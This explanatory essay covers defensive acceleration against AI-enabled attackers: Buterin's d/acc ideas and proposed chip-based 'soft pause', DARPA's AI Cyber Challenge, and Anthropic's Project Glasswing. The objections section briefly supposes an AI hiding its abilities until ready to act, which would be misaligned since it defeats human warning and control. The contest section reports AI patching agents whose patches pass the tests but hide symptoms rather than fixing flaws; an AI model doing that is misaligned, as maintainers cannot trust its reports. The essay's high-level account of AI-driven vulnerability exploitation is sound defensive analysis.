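# Society's attack surface against AI-enabled attackers: hardening and defensive acceleration

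## Society as a target, and Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could get into a system or harm it. Security engineers mostly use the term for computers, where those points include login pages, open network connections and any code that reads data from outside. A society has an attack surface too. Part of it is software. A flaw in a popular image-decoding library exposes every phone and server that runs the library. Part is physical. If an engineer can switch a waterworks' pumps from home, anyone with the engineer's password can too. Institutions make up the rest, because they run on routines for deciding whom to believe. A clerk who approves a large payment because the caller sounds like the finance director may have followed the routine correctly, but its designer assumed that voices are hard to fake, and AI has made them easy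 to fake.

Most of the vocabulary comes from software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. Suppose a researcher finds one in an open-source program by fuzzing, which means feeding the program large numbers of altered inputs to see which make it fail. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the people responsible for the program do not know about it. The researcher reports it privately to the maintainer, the person (often a volunteer) who decides what goes into the project, and publishes nothing until a fix is out or a set time, commonly 90 days, has passed. This is called coordinated disclosure. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch, because it protects only those who do.

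An attacker can get in first at several points. Someone may have found the zero-day earlier and written an exploit, an input or program that makes use of it. The report may leak, or sit unread while a second person finds the same flaw. Once the patch is released, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack machines that haven't been updated. A waterworks can take years to update. The clerk's office also needs a patch, perhaps a rule that staff call the director back on a known number, and every office has to install it separately by training people.

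### Why direction matters as well as speed

How quickly a society can shrink its attack surface depends partly on which technologies people build first. In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, addressed which to build first in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He was replying to a manifesto published the month before by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets.

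Buterin agrees with Andreessen about a good deal. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the two world wars appear as dips in a line that keeps rising, and he concludes that delaying technology in general by even a decade would do great harm. They differ on whether technological progress needs to be steered. Buterin argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some can undo the harm others do, but he does not expect profit-maximizing companies to find the right ones on their own. He points to London's air, which is far cleaner than in the Great Smog of 1952, and to the ozone layer, which is recovering. In both cases newer technology repaired damage done by older technology, but only because people set out to make it happen, through the Montreal Protocol in the case of ozone.

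Buterin worries that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, and that the people who take charge to prevent this might also be dangerous. In 2023, OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that the same tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. He thinks too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that they will use it well. So he looks for protections that put nobody in charge.

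This is why he cares about the offense–defense balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop the attack. He argues that people can more easily be free where defense is easy. Switzerland devolves a great deal of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it has survived partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia that the anthropologist James C. Scott wrote about, stayed outside state control for similar reasons. His example of the opposite is the Eurasian steppe, where the open terrain gave little protection against attackers on horseback.

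These examples are weak historical evidence because Buterin chose cases that fit his argument, and elsewhere in the essay he concedes that local strongmen can steal and oppress in places beyond a ruler's reach. The mechanism behind the examples seems stronger. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of each hacker if computers are secure, and less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive fast.

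Buterin had met a small version of the problem in Gitcoin Grants, a program that pays for shared projects by quadratic funding, which sets a project's funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each would direct $10,000 to a project, before any scaling to fit the budget, while one person giving $100 would direct only $100. Donors had no way to show that a project does harm, so he proposed letting them pay to reduce its funding. Lots of people hated the idea. He thinks groups without a central authority handle rewards far better than punishments, and so govern themselves better when they have less to punish.

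### What the "d" stands for

Buterin calls this approach "d/acc", a play on "e/acc", the "effective accelerationist" movement, which wants technological progress in general to go faster. The "d" has several meanings. "Defense" refers to technologies that make attacks harder or less harmful, and "differential" to developing those technologies faster than the ones that help attackers. "Decentralization" refers to who holds control, and "democracy" to how a community makes decisions.

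In a sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) drops defense, decentralization and acceleration one at a time to show how easily a society could pursue two without the third. A state that makes everybody wear a recording device has defense without decentralization, and the central authority may turn out to be the source of the danger. Giving everyone powerful technology without considering defense risks a catastrophe, or a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. Buterin thinks that defending while holding back technology in general is also unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

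The differential part is the oldest. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The order of arrival matters because a vaccine factory that can switch to a new virus within weeks is most valuable if it exists before somebody engineers the virus. Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of Bostrom's idea, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. In 2023, though, he mainly adopted the part about speeding up beneficial technologies.

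### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into a world of atoms and a world of bits. The world of atoms covers large-scale physical defense and biological defense. He divides the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defense when agreement is easy, as with a stolen password, and information defense when agreement is hard, as with a misleading news story.

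For physical defense, he focuses less on missile shields than on infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, because he expects that breakdown to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. The technology is mature, but it meets only half of his test because a single company, SpaceX, runs the network. ForkLog reports that he has since said any serious project needs a "decentralization model" as well as a business model. Solar panels and batteries, which he added to the list in 2025, come closer to meeting his test, at least where nobody can switch them off over the internet.

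Buterin has put money into biological defense through Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021. It pays for open-source work on vaccines, cheap tests, air filters and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects the air in a room. The approach is modeled on the work of nineteenth-century engineers who beat cholera by cleaning the water. Unlike most defenses, an air filter removes a virus that nobody has sequenced yet, and it does so whether or not people follow instructions. Progress has been modest. In a January 2025 essay, Buterin cited advances in open-source vaccines and a "growing recognition" of the value of healthy indoor air, which falls short of having filters in most buildings. He also noted that the leading vaccine projects were still proprietary. The pocket device that detects a new virus from a single breath appears in the same essay,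 in a fictional story set in 2042.

Cyber defense has advanced the most. Buterin's examples in 2023 were separate security chips in phones, browsers that keep programs away from a user's files, and hardened operating systems. As evidence that defense can work, he noted that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency had not been stolen for over a decade, even though any successful hacker could take it anonymously. His point is fair, but people guarding their own money have a motive that the owner of an old pump controller lacks.

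By 2026 Buterin had shifted his hopes to formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Most discussion of AI and security was about how much easier AI makes it to find vulnerabilities. Inabinet (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, describes Buterin as taking the contrarian side in May by predicting that AI-assisted verification will become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* summarizes his design, in which engineers verify only a small core and confine the rest to sandboxes, so that a faulty component cannot reach the core. Verification is limited because a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify.

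The best example of information defense is Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on Twitter (now X). Its algorithm picks notes that users from across the political spectrum rate as helpful, so one side cannot push a note through by numbers alone. In January 2025, Buterin judged that it was still doing well and that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had just had a breakout year. Neither would help the clerk on a call with the fake finance director, because a crowd cannot rate a private call. For that kind of fraud, Buterin has suggested tools closer to the user, such as cryptocurrency wallets and browsers that warn people about what they are about to sign.

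### Liability and the soft pause

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all these defensive technologies, so somebody has to slow down the dangerous ones. He admitted that his 2023 essay had offered little beyond vague appeals on how to do that. His 2025 answer addresses this other half of Bostrom's principle, the slowing of dangerous technologies.

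Buterin is wary of most regulation. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but by his figures the Chinese lab DeepSeek later trained a leading model for $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

Buterin prefers legal liability, which would let people sue whoever causes the damage. He would start with users, because they decide how to use a model and because their fear of lawsuits would push developers toward tools that follow the user's intent and away from systems that act on their own. But a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, and to developers, who build it.

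Buterin's most original suggestion is to also hold liable the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over while doing catastrophic harm. A company whose servers were used in an attack would pay for having left them unsecured, which gives everyone with a computer or a laboratory a reason to secure it. He likes the idea partly because such owners are more likely to have money. Some do, but hospitals and small-town utilities also own a lot of vulnerable equipment, and liability would not give them the staff to fix it before an attack.

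If liability is too weak, Buterin would build the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, and leave consumer devices alone.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each publish a digital signature.
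3. The chip lets the hardware go on running only if it receives all three.
4. If there are signs that an AI is about to do catastrophic damage, a body withholds its signature, and within a week the hardware stops.

The same three signatures unlock every machine or none, because they are not tied to particular devices. No government could keep its own data centers running while its rivals' were shut down, and a military exemption would be hard to arrange. The cut would leave 1% to 10% of the world's computing power, and Buterin thinks a cut that large could decide whether people win or lose a fast contest with a runaway system. He says that until the cut is used, having the ability to make it would burden developers little.

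That last claim looks optimistic. Since the chips need all three signatures, any one of the bodies, or an attacker who disabled one, could halt the world's AI data centers. The more hospitals and power grids depend on AI, the more the pause button becomes part of the attack surface. Buterin concedes that liability and the pause both have gaps and calls them temporary, reasoning that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

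### Buterin's position in 2026

People still propose acting on hardware. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports that in early November Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centers. Ten days later, in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argued for a pause on AI itself, saying that people can stop AI but need to target the chips.

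At the end of the month, Buterin criticized "plan C", which many safety-minded people in the AI companies find attractive and which the blogger Scott Alexander had defended. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety race ahead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes truly dangerous, make one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is functionally the same as open nationalism about AI, because both rest on the premise "we are the good guys". Borrowing a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing, he asks for asymmetric weapons, which work better in good hands than in bad ones, whereas a lead in computing power works equally well in both. He claims only "medium confidence" in these views.

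EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes his alternative as a combination of public access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Public access fits badly with his 2025 argument that liability for deployers could cope with open models largely because the most powerful models would probably be closed. If anyone can download a powerful model, there may be no deployer to sue.

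### Objections

Much of what d/acc would accelerate can help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds vulnerabilities for a maintainer, for example, works just as well for a thief. Buterin answers that every useful principle is blurry at the edges. People disagree about whether heavy taxes reduce freedom or increase it, but they don't give up on freedom as a result. He classes nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral.

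The answer is good enough for air filters and formal proofs, since it is hard to hurt anyone with either. It is weaker for programs that find vulnerabilities, because attackers and defenders use them to do the same thing. Whether such a program protects anyone depends on who runs it first and how soon people install the patches. The same is true of open models. EconoTimes reports Buterin's argument that they broaden access to defensive tools, but they also broaden access to offensive ones.

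Time is a harder problem, because smog and ozone loss were slow disasters. Londoners breathed filthy air for generations before it improved, and the ozone layer has been recovering for decades. People could study the damage and try again when a remedy fell short. An attacker much more capable than people might not allow a second try, and Buterin himself writes that a superintelligent AI could leave no survivors.

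Buterin has two replies, one implicit in the 2023 essay and one from 2025. The first is that many of the defenses he favors, such as filters that are already running and proofs that have already been checked, are in place before anyone knows what the attack will be. The second is that a soft pause would gain time, and he argues that a year of wartime effort can achieve more than decades of complacency. Both replies depend on people acting early. Someone has to install the filters and chip locks in quiet years, when they look like a waste of money, and the pause needs a warning that arrives before the damage does. A system that hid its abilities until it was ready would give no such warning. Human attackers with AI tools will probably come in increasing numbers and leave survivors who can learn from each attack, so the replies work against them. They work considerably less well against the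 sudden superintelligence that the objectors have in mind.

Defensive acceleration also raises the question of who decides what counts as defensive. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), written two days after the first essay came out, the physicist Michael Nielsen admired Buterin's synthesis and described it as a stance that does not reduce to "stop", "go faster" or "maximize profit". But if the profit motive will not lead to the right technologies, something else must, and in 2023 Buterin wrote little about which market changes would do so. A government office for approving defensive technology would be the kind of central authority he wants to avoid.

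The 2025 essay offers a partial answer, a method for funding public goods that Buterin calls deep funding. People are bad at answering global questions. In one well-known study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to outcome C, and by how much. Each juror sees a small random sample of these comparisons. Anyone may enter an AI model that fills in the rest, and the weighted mix of models that agrees best with the jurors determines the final allocation. This could direct money to an obscure maintainer who would be overlooked in a popularity contest. However, the method doesn't determine which outcomes deserve funding, so whoever chooses outcome C largely decides what counts as defense.

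Liability handles this difficulty better, because a court can determine who caused the harm afterward without having to classify the technology in advance. Companies then avoid whatever is likely to get them sued. But liability cannot be applied to the militaries that worry Buterin most, and it works only if the courts still function after an attack.

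## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: machines that find and patch flaws

A prize is another way to pay for defensive technology. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams competed to build the best cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and patches vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA chose open-source code as the target because critical infrastructure depends on it and volunteers maintain much of it. ARPA-H, a government agency for health research, joined in 2024 because of growing attacks on hospitals. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the agency committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use.

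DARPA had run a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but it used programs written for the contest that ran on a simplified computer system. This time the competing systems had to work on real projects, such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, a network analyzer with 4.9 million lines of code. The competing systems could also use large language models.

### Planted flaws and points for patches

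The organizers planted flaws in copies of real C and Java projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand because a language model might have memorized published ones during training.

Forty-two teams entered. A semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven, each of which received $2 million to continue, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition at DEF CON* (2025). The fullest account of the final is *SoK* (2026) by Zhang, Park and colleagues, who include members of three finalist teams, among them the winner, and of the company that organized the contest. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The systems had no internet access except to approved models and the resources needed to build the systems, according to Team Atlanta's *ATLANTIS*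 (2025).

Some challenges covered a whole project, and others covered only a batch of changes, such as new code from a contributor. A team earned up to two points for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and up to six for a patch. It earned up to one point for correctly judging whether a code scanner's warning was real. Matching the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw earned up to seven points, and a wrong match could lose as many. The organizers based these values on how much of a developer's time each item would save or waste. Last-minute submissions earned half as much as immediate ones. Wrong submissions also reduced a team's points for the challenge, but a team that was wrong half the time lost only 6%.

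Andrew Carney, who ran the program, said in the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that it emphasized patches because many people were already working on automated discovery and the gap was in patching. Maintainers had noticed the gap too. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *OSS-CRS* that curl stopped paying for reported flaws after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video program, criticized Google for sending valid reports without patches.

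In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if its system had also proved that the flaw existed, which hurt systems that were good at repairs but poor at discovery. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs, which made it harder to score with a patch that blocked only one input.

### From a failing input to a patch

One of the planted flaws was in Commons Compress, a Java library for packing and unpacking archives. An archive contains a name for each file, and a malicious name can cause the file to be saved outside the folder the user chose, perhaps overwriting a system file. A safe program cleans up such names. The altered code cleaned them up before decoding them, so an attacker could hide the dangerous characters in the percent codes that web addresses use.

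A cyber reasoning system usually starts fuzzing at once. The fuzzer passes each randomly altered input to a harness, a small program that feeds it to the code under test. If an input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Checks called sanitizers stop the program when it does something forbidden, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. The method suits C, where many flaws involve memory. A fuzzer is unlikely to produce a correctly encoded file name by chance, and it gets little feedback to guide it toward one.

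A language model can detect from the code that the two steps are in the wrong order and write a short Python script that builds an archive to trigger the flaw. If the archive failed to trigger it, most of the finalists' systems still gave it to the fuzzer, because an archive that almost works is a good starting point for random changes. An input that sets off a sanitizer gives the system proof of the flaw.

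A patching agent, a language model that can search the code and run tools, then works back from the crash report to the cause. In this example, it should find that the names need decoding first and swap the two steps. The system rebuilds the program, checks that the proof no longer works and, in six of the seven designs, runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again. Several systems also checked whether one patch stopped other proofs they had collected, to avoid submitting the same repair repeatedly.

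Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, included almost any method that contributed something the others didn't. Its system, Atlantis, ran several independent bug-finders that shared promising inputs, and eight patching agents of different designs. It stopped working on a flaw once any agent produced a patch that passed. The team's leader, Taesoo Kim, told The Record that traditional software analysis still had "huge value". But Chin and colleagues note that one such component, which solves for the input needed to reach a particular piece of code, contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results.

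FuzzingBrain, a much simpler system built by one of the smallest teams, came fourth. It ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel with 23 strategies for prompting language models, most of them short scripts, and AI wrote over 90% of its code. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that FuzzingBrain found 28 flaws, including six zero-days, and patched 14. It scored 39% of Atlantis's points at 73% of the running cost. The gap in patch accuracy was larger, with 14 of its 60 patches correct, compared with 31 of 37 for Atlantis.

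### Results and costs

In August 2025, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the seven systems together had found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, down from two hours in the semifinal. Team Atlanta won $4 million, the New York security firm Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million.

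The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the contest's database, count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

News reports from that month give different success rates because DARPA first said it had planted 70 flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

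| Planted flaws | Semifinal (of 59) | Final, first figure (of 70) | Final, corrected (of 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The correction does not explain the other seven. Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws in the 48 scored challenges and mention five more challenges that the organizers did not score, which may have contained the seven. The teams patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA's corrected page wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified.

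DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the bounties companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gives $152 as the cost of any one success, whether a proof, a patch, a correct judgment on a warning or a matched set. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws they patched gives about $8,350 per flaw, or 55 times DARPA's average.

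That sum overstates what one organization would pay, because it includes seven teams doing much of the same work. Based on the submission counts in Zhang and colleagues, the teams produced about 99 correct patches, many for the same flaws, at a cost of roughly $3,600 each. The $152 figure is hard to reproduce, because it would require about 2,360 successes and the same counts give roughly 430 correct submissions without duplicates. Duplicates may explain the gap, since one team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. All these figures exclude two years of engineering. The teams received $14 million toward that work after the semifinal alone.

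### What decided the ranking

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, without any language model, on the flawed projects. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They gave the fuzzer ideal conditions, pointing it at the harnesses that could reach a flaw, running it on 16 processor cores for up to six hours each time, and counting a flaw if any of three runs found it. The organizers had also designed many of the C flaws to test patching and made them easy to find.

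The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, and Zhang and colleagues largely credit language models for this. Fifteen of the 22 were in batches of code changes, where a model could read the new lines and work out a failing input directly. Models also handled compressed data and strict file formats, which random changes usually break. Neither the teams' systems nor the fuzzer found seven other flaws. Two of these, in curl, required an input that had passed correctly through several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models' small errors added up over those steps.

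Outages explain more of the ranking than differences in ability do. Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once built. Zhang and colleagues think this probably crippled the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, which competed well early on and then nearly stopped scoring. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Atlantis failed on one Java project but scored in every phase, and finished with 392.8 points to 219.4 for second-placed Trail of Bits. Theori would have come second without its penalty for wrong submissions.

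Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably running a standard fuzzer and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of which design is best. Atlantis's uptime may have contributed as much to its win as its eight patching agents did.

### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

The automatic checks show that the program builds, that inputs known to trigger the flaw no longer do so, and that the project's tests still succeed. A patch can pass all three checks without removing the vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving two general-purpose patching agents a proof and a crash report for each flaw. Experts then read every patch that passed and judged that 20 of the 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code (38%) and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent (46%) were wrong.

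The more accurate finalists did better. The organizers rejected 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits'. Shellphish had none rejected, but it submitted only 11. Its system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch.

Some wrong patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. Agents tended to stop an infinite loop in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, by capping the number of repetitions. Other patches broke something else. A patch to the image library libavif stopped a crash but gave pictures the wrong colors at the edges. In Commons Compress, an agent rewrote the links inside archives when it only needed to check where they pointed. Another agent patched systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, by removing an instruction that freed memory, which caused a memory leak.

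A patch that closes only one route to a flaw can be worse than a slow repair, because the maintainer stops looking and an attacker may find another route. The agents in this experiment used models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues point to much better models since then, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and error rates have probably fallen. But a better model does not make the tests stricter, so someone still has to read the patches or build better checks.

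### Use outside the contest

All seven teams released their systems as open-source software, as the rules required. In March 2026, Chin and colleagues found that the systems were still largely unusable by other people. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud service, which no longer existed, and one system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. About half the teams had since published a version or a guide for running their systems locally, including one from Trail of Bits for laptops.

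Chin and colleagues adapted the bug-finding parts of Atlantis to run on a single machine. Each part took between one and a little over four days of work to adapt. They ran the result on eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each, with a $50 limit on model fees per run, and found ten new flaws, three of them serious. They read every patch themselves before sending it. By publication, maintainers had fixed three of the flaws and confirmed a fourth, but had not responded about the other six.

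DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that, by March, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. They earned $10,000 per flaw, or $830,000 in total. The teams also had to change their systems to write reports that people could read, instead of data for a scoring program.

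Large companies have also started to do this sorting for maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, November 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects.

Infrastructure operators have been slower to take up the tools. DARPA introduced the teams to operators and their suppliers, but by May 2026 Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organizations. Tyler Nighswander, a Theori researcher, told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators don't understand how the systems would work on their equipment and others think their own security staff are enough. Others are interested but cannot get permission, which he called the biggest obstacle so far. Theori sells these tools, and operators might explain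 their reluctance differently. Many run old, heavily customized machines on which any patch is hard to test. Given how many patches passed the contest's tests but were wrong, operators have good reason to be careful with AI-written ones.

The most successful partnership so far is between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services, which look for flaws in medical devices and have fixed many. Trail of Bits had to build a new system because the software in these devices usually comes as machine code without the source, and language models analyze machine code poorly. Carney expects operators who decline help to benefit indirectly, since their suppliers build open-source packages into the equipment. They will benefit only if the supplier adopts the repaired version and the operator installs it.

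## Project Glasswing: flaws found faster than they are fixed

Eight months after DARPA's final, Anthropic had a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This ability came from the model's general skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and gave it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own code first.

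*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April 7 announcement, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned over 40 more organizations. It also described early finds. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

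### The case for a head start

If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can use the first flaw they find immediately, while defenders still have to check each flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. Early access lets defenders start that slow work before attackers start searching. It helps only if attackers lack an equally good model in the meantime, and if defenders spend the time fixing flaws as well as finding them.

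On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic, 2026). It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which would end the head start between December 2026 and June 2027. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, which about 200 organizations had.

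The head start may have been smaller than that. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but maintained that these models missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found.

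The best evidence for a real difference comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older public model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. On exploitation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The restriction probably hindered attackers more in building exploits than in finding flaws, since they could find many of the flaws with models already on sale.

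As comparable models reached the public, Anthropic began basing its restrictions on the user rather than the model. SecurityWeek reported that in August, customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, began using the newer Mythos 5 to scan their own code, without direct access to the model. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) described the broader arrangement in October. Anyone can use models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but their safeguards block most security work. Vetted professionals apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks, and Glasswing's members moved into the least restricted one.

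The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 50 cyber tasks, safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt for ordinary users of Opus 5.5. They stopped 46 tasks for users in the defensive tier and none for authorized penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Users in the defensive tier therefore still can't do much of what a defender might want to try. Anthropic's blocks also don't apply to other companies' models. In November, Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure*, for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, that language models had already made attackers faster at finding and exploiting flaws.

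### From candidate to patch

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects itself, and it publishes the results on a dashboard. Each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces is a candidate. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates, judge whether they are real and how serious they are, and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without that check, in some cases because they have asked for everything.

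By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 6,009 valid. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports across 680 projects and had patched 629 of the flaws. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the same kinds of counts for May 22.

| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
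|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. Some of the backlog will never need a patch, because it includes mistaken reports and flaws maintainers do not consider worth fixing.

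Of the 5,087 reports, the outside firms had reviewed only 1,862, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly. This leaves roughly 4,100 findings that the firms had confirmed but that were still unreported. Some duplicate known problems, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that nobody has had time to report. Too few experts are available to check the candidates, and the maintainers who receive the checked reports have too little time to act on them.

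In May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found took an average of two weeks to patch. That average covers only flaws patched in the project's first weeks, but it suggests that most of the delay comes before repair begins. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

### The dispute over the numbers

The harshest critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". He includes only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists them one by one. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI site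 KIberblick, reconciles the two figures by treating the 217 as part of the 629.

Garrity also points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. But VulnCheck's own September analysis cites an Anthropic figure of 421 flaws fixed upstream (in the project's own code), and that figure had risen by 208 by November, so fixing was slow but had not stalled. Some coverage made the record look even worse by dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, most of which were never reported to maintainers.

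Garrity's figures on exploitation are harder to interpret. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. That is about 0.5% of the year's total, and VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have used. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. He may be right, but the number could also be low because defenders found the flaws first.

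His doubts about the 94.2% validity rate are better supported. The rate covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed, and they prioritized those rated serious, so it may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. It also counts a finding as valid if somebody had already reported the flaw or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code. A "valid" report can therefore be useless to the maintainer. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

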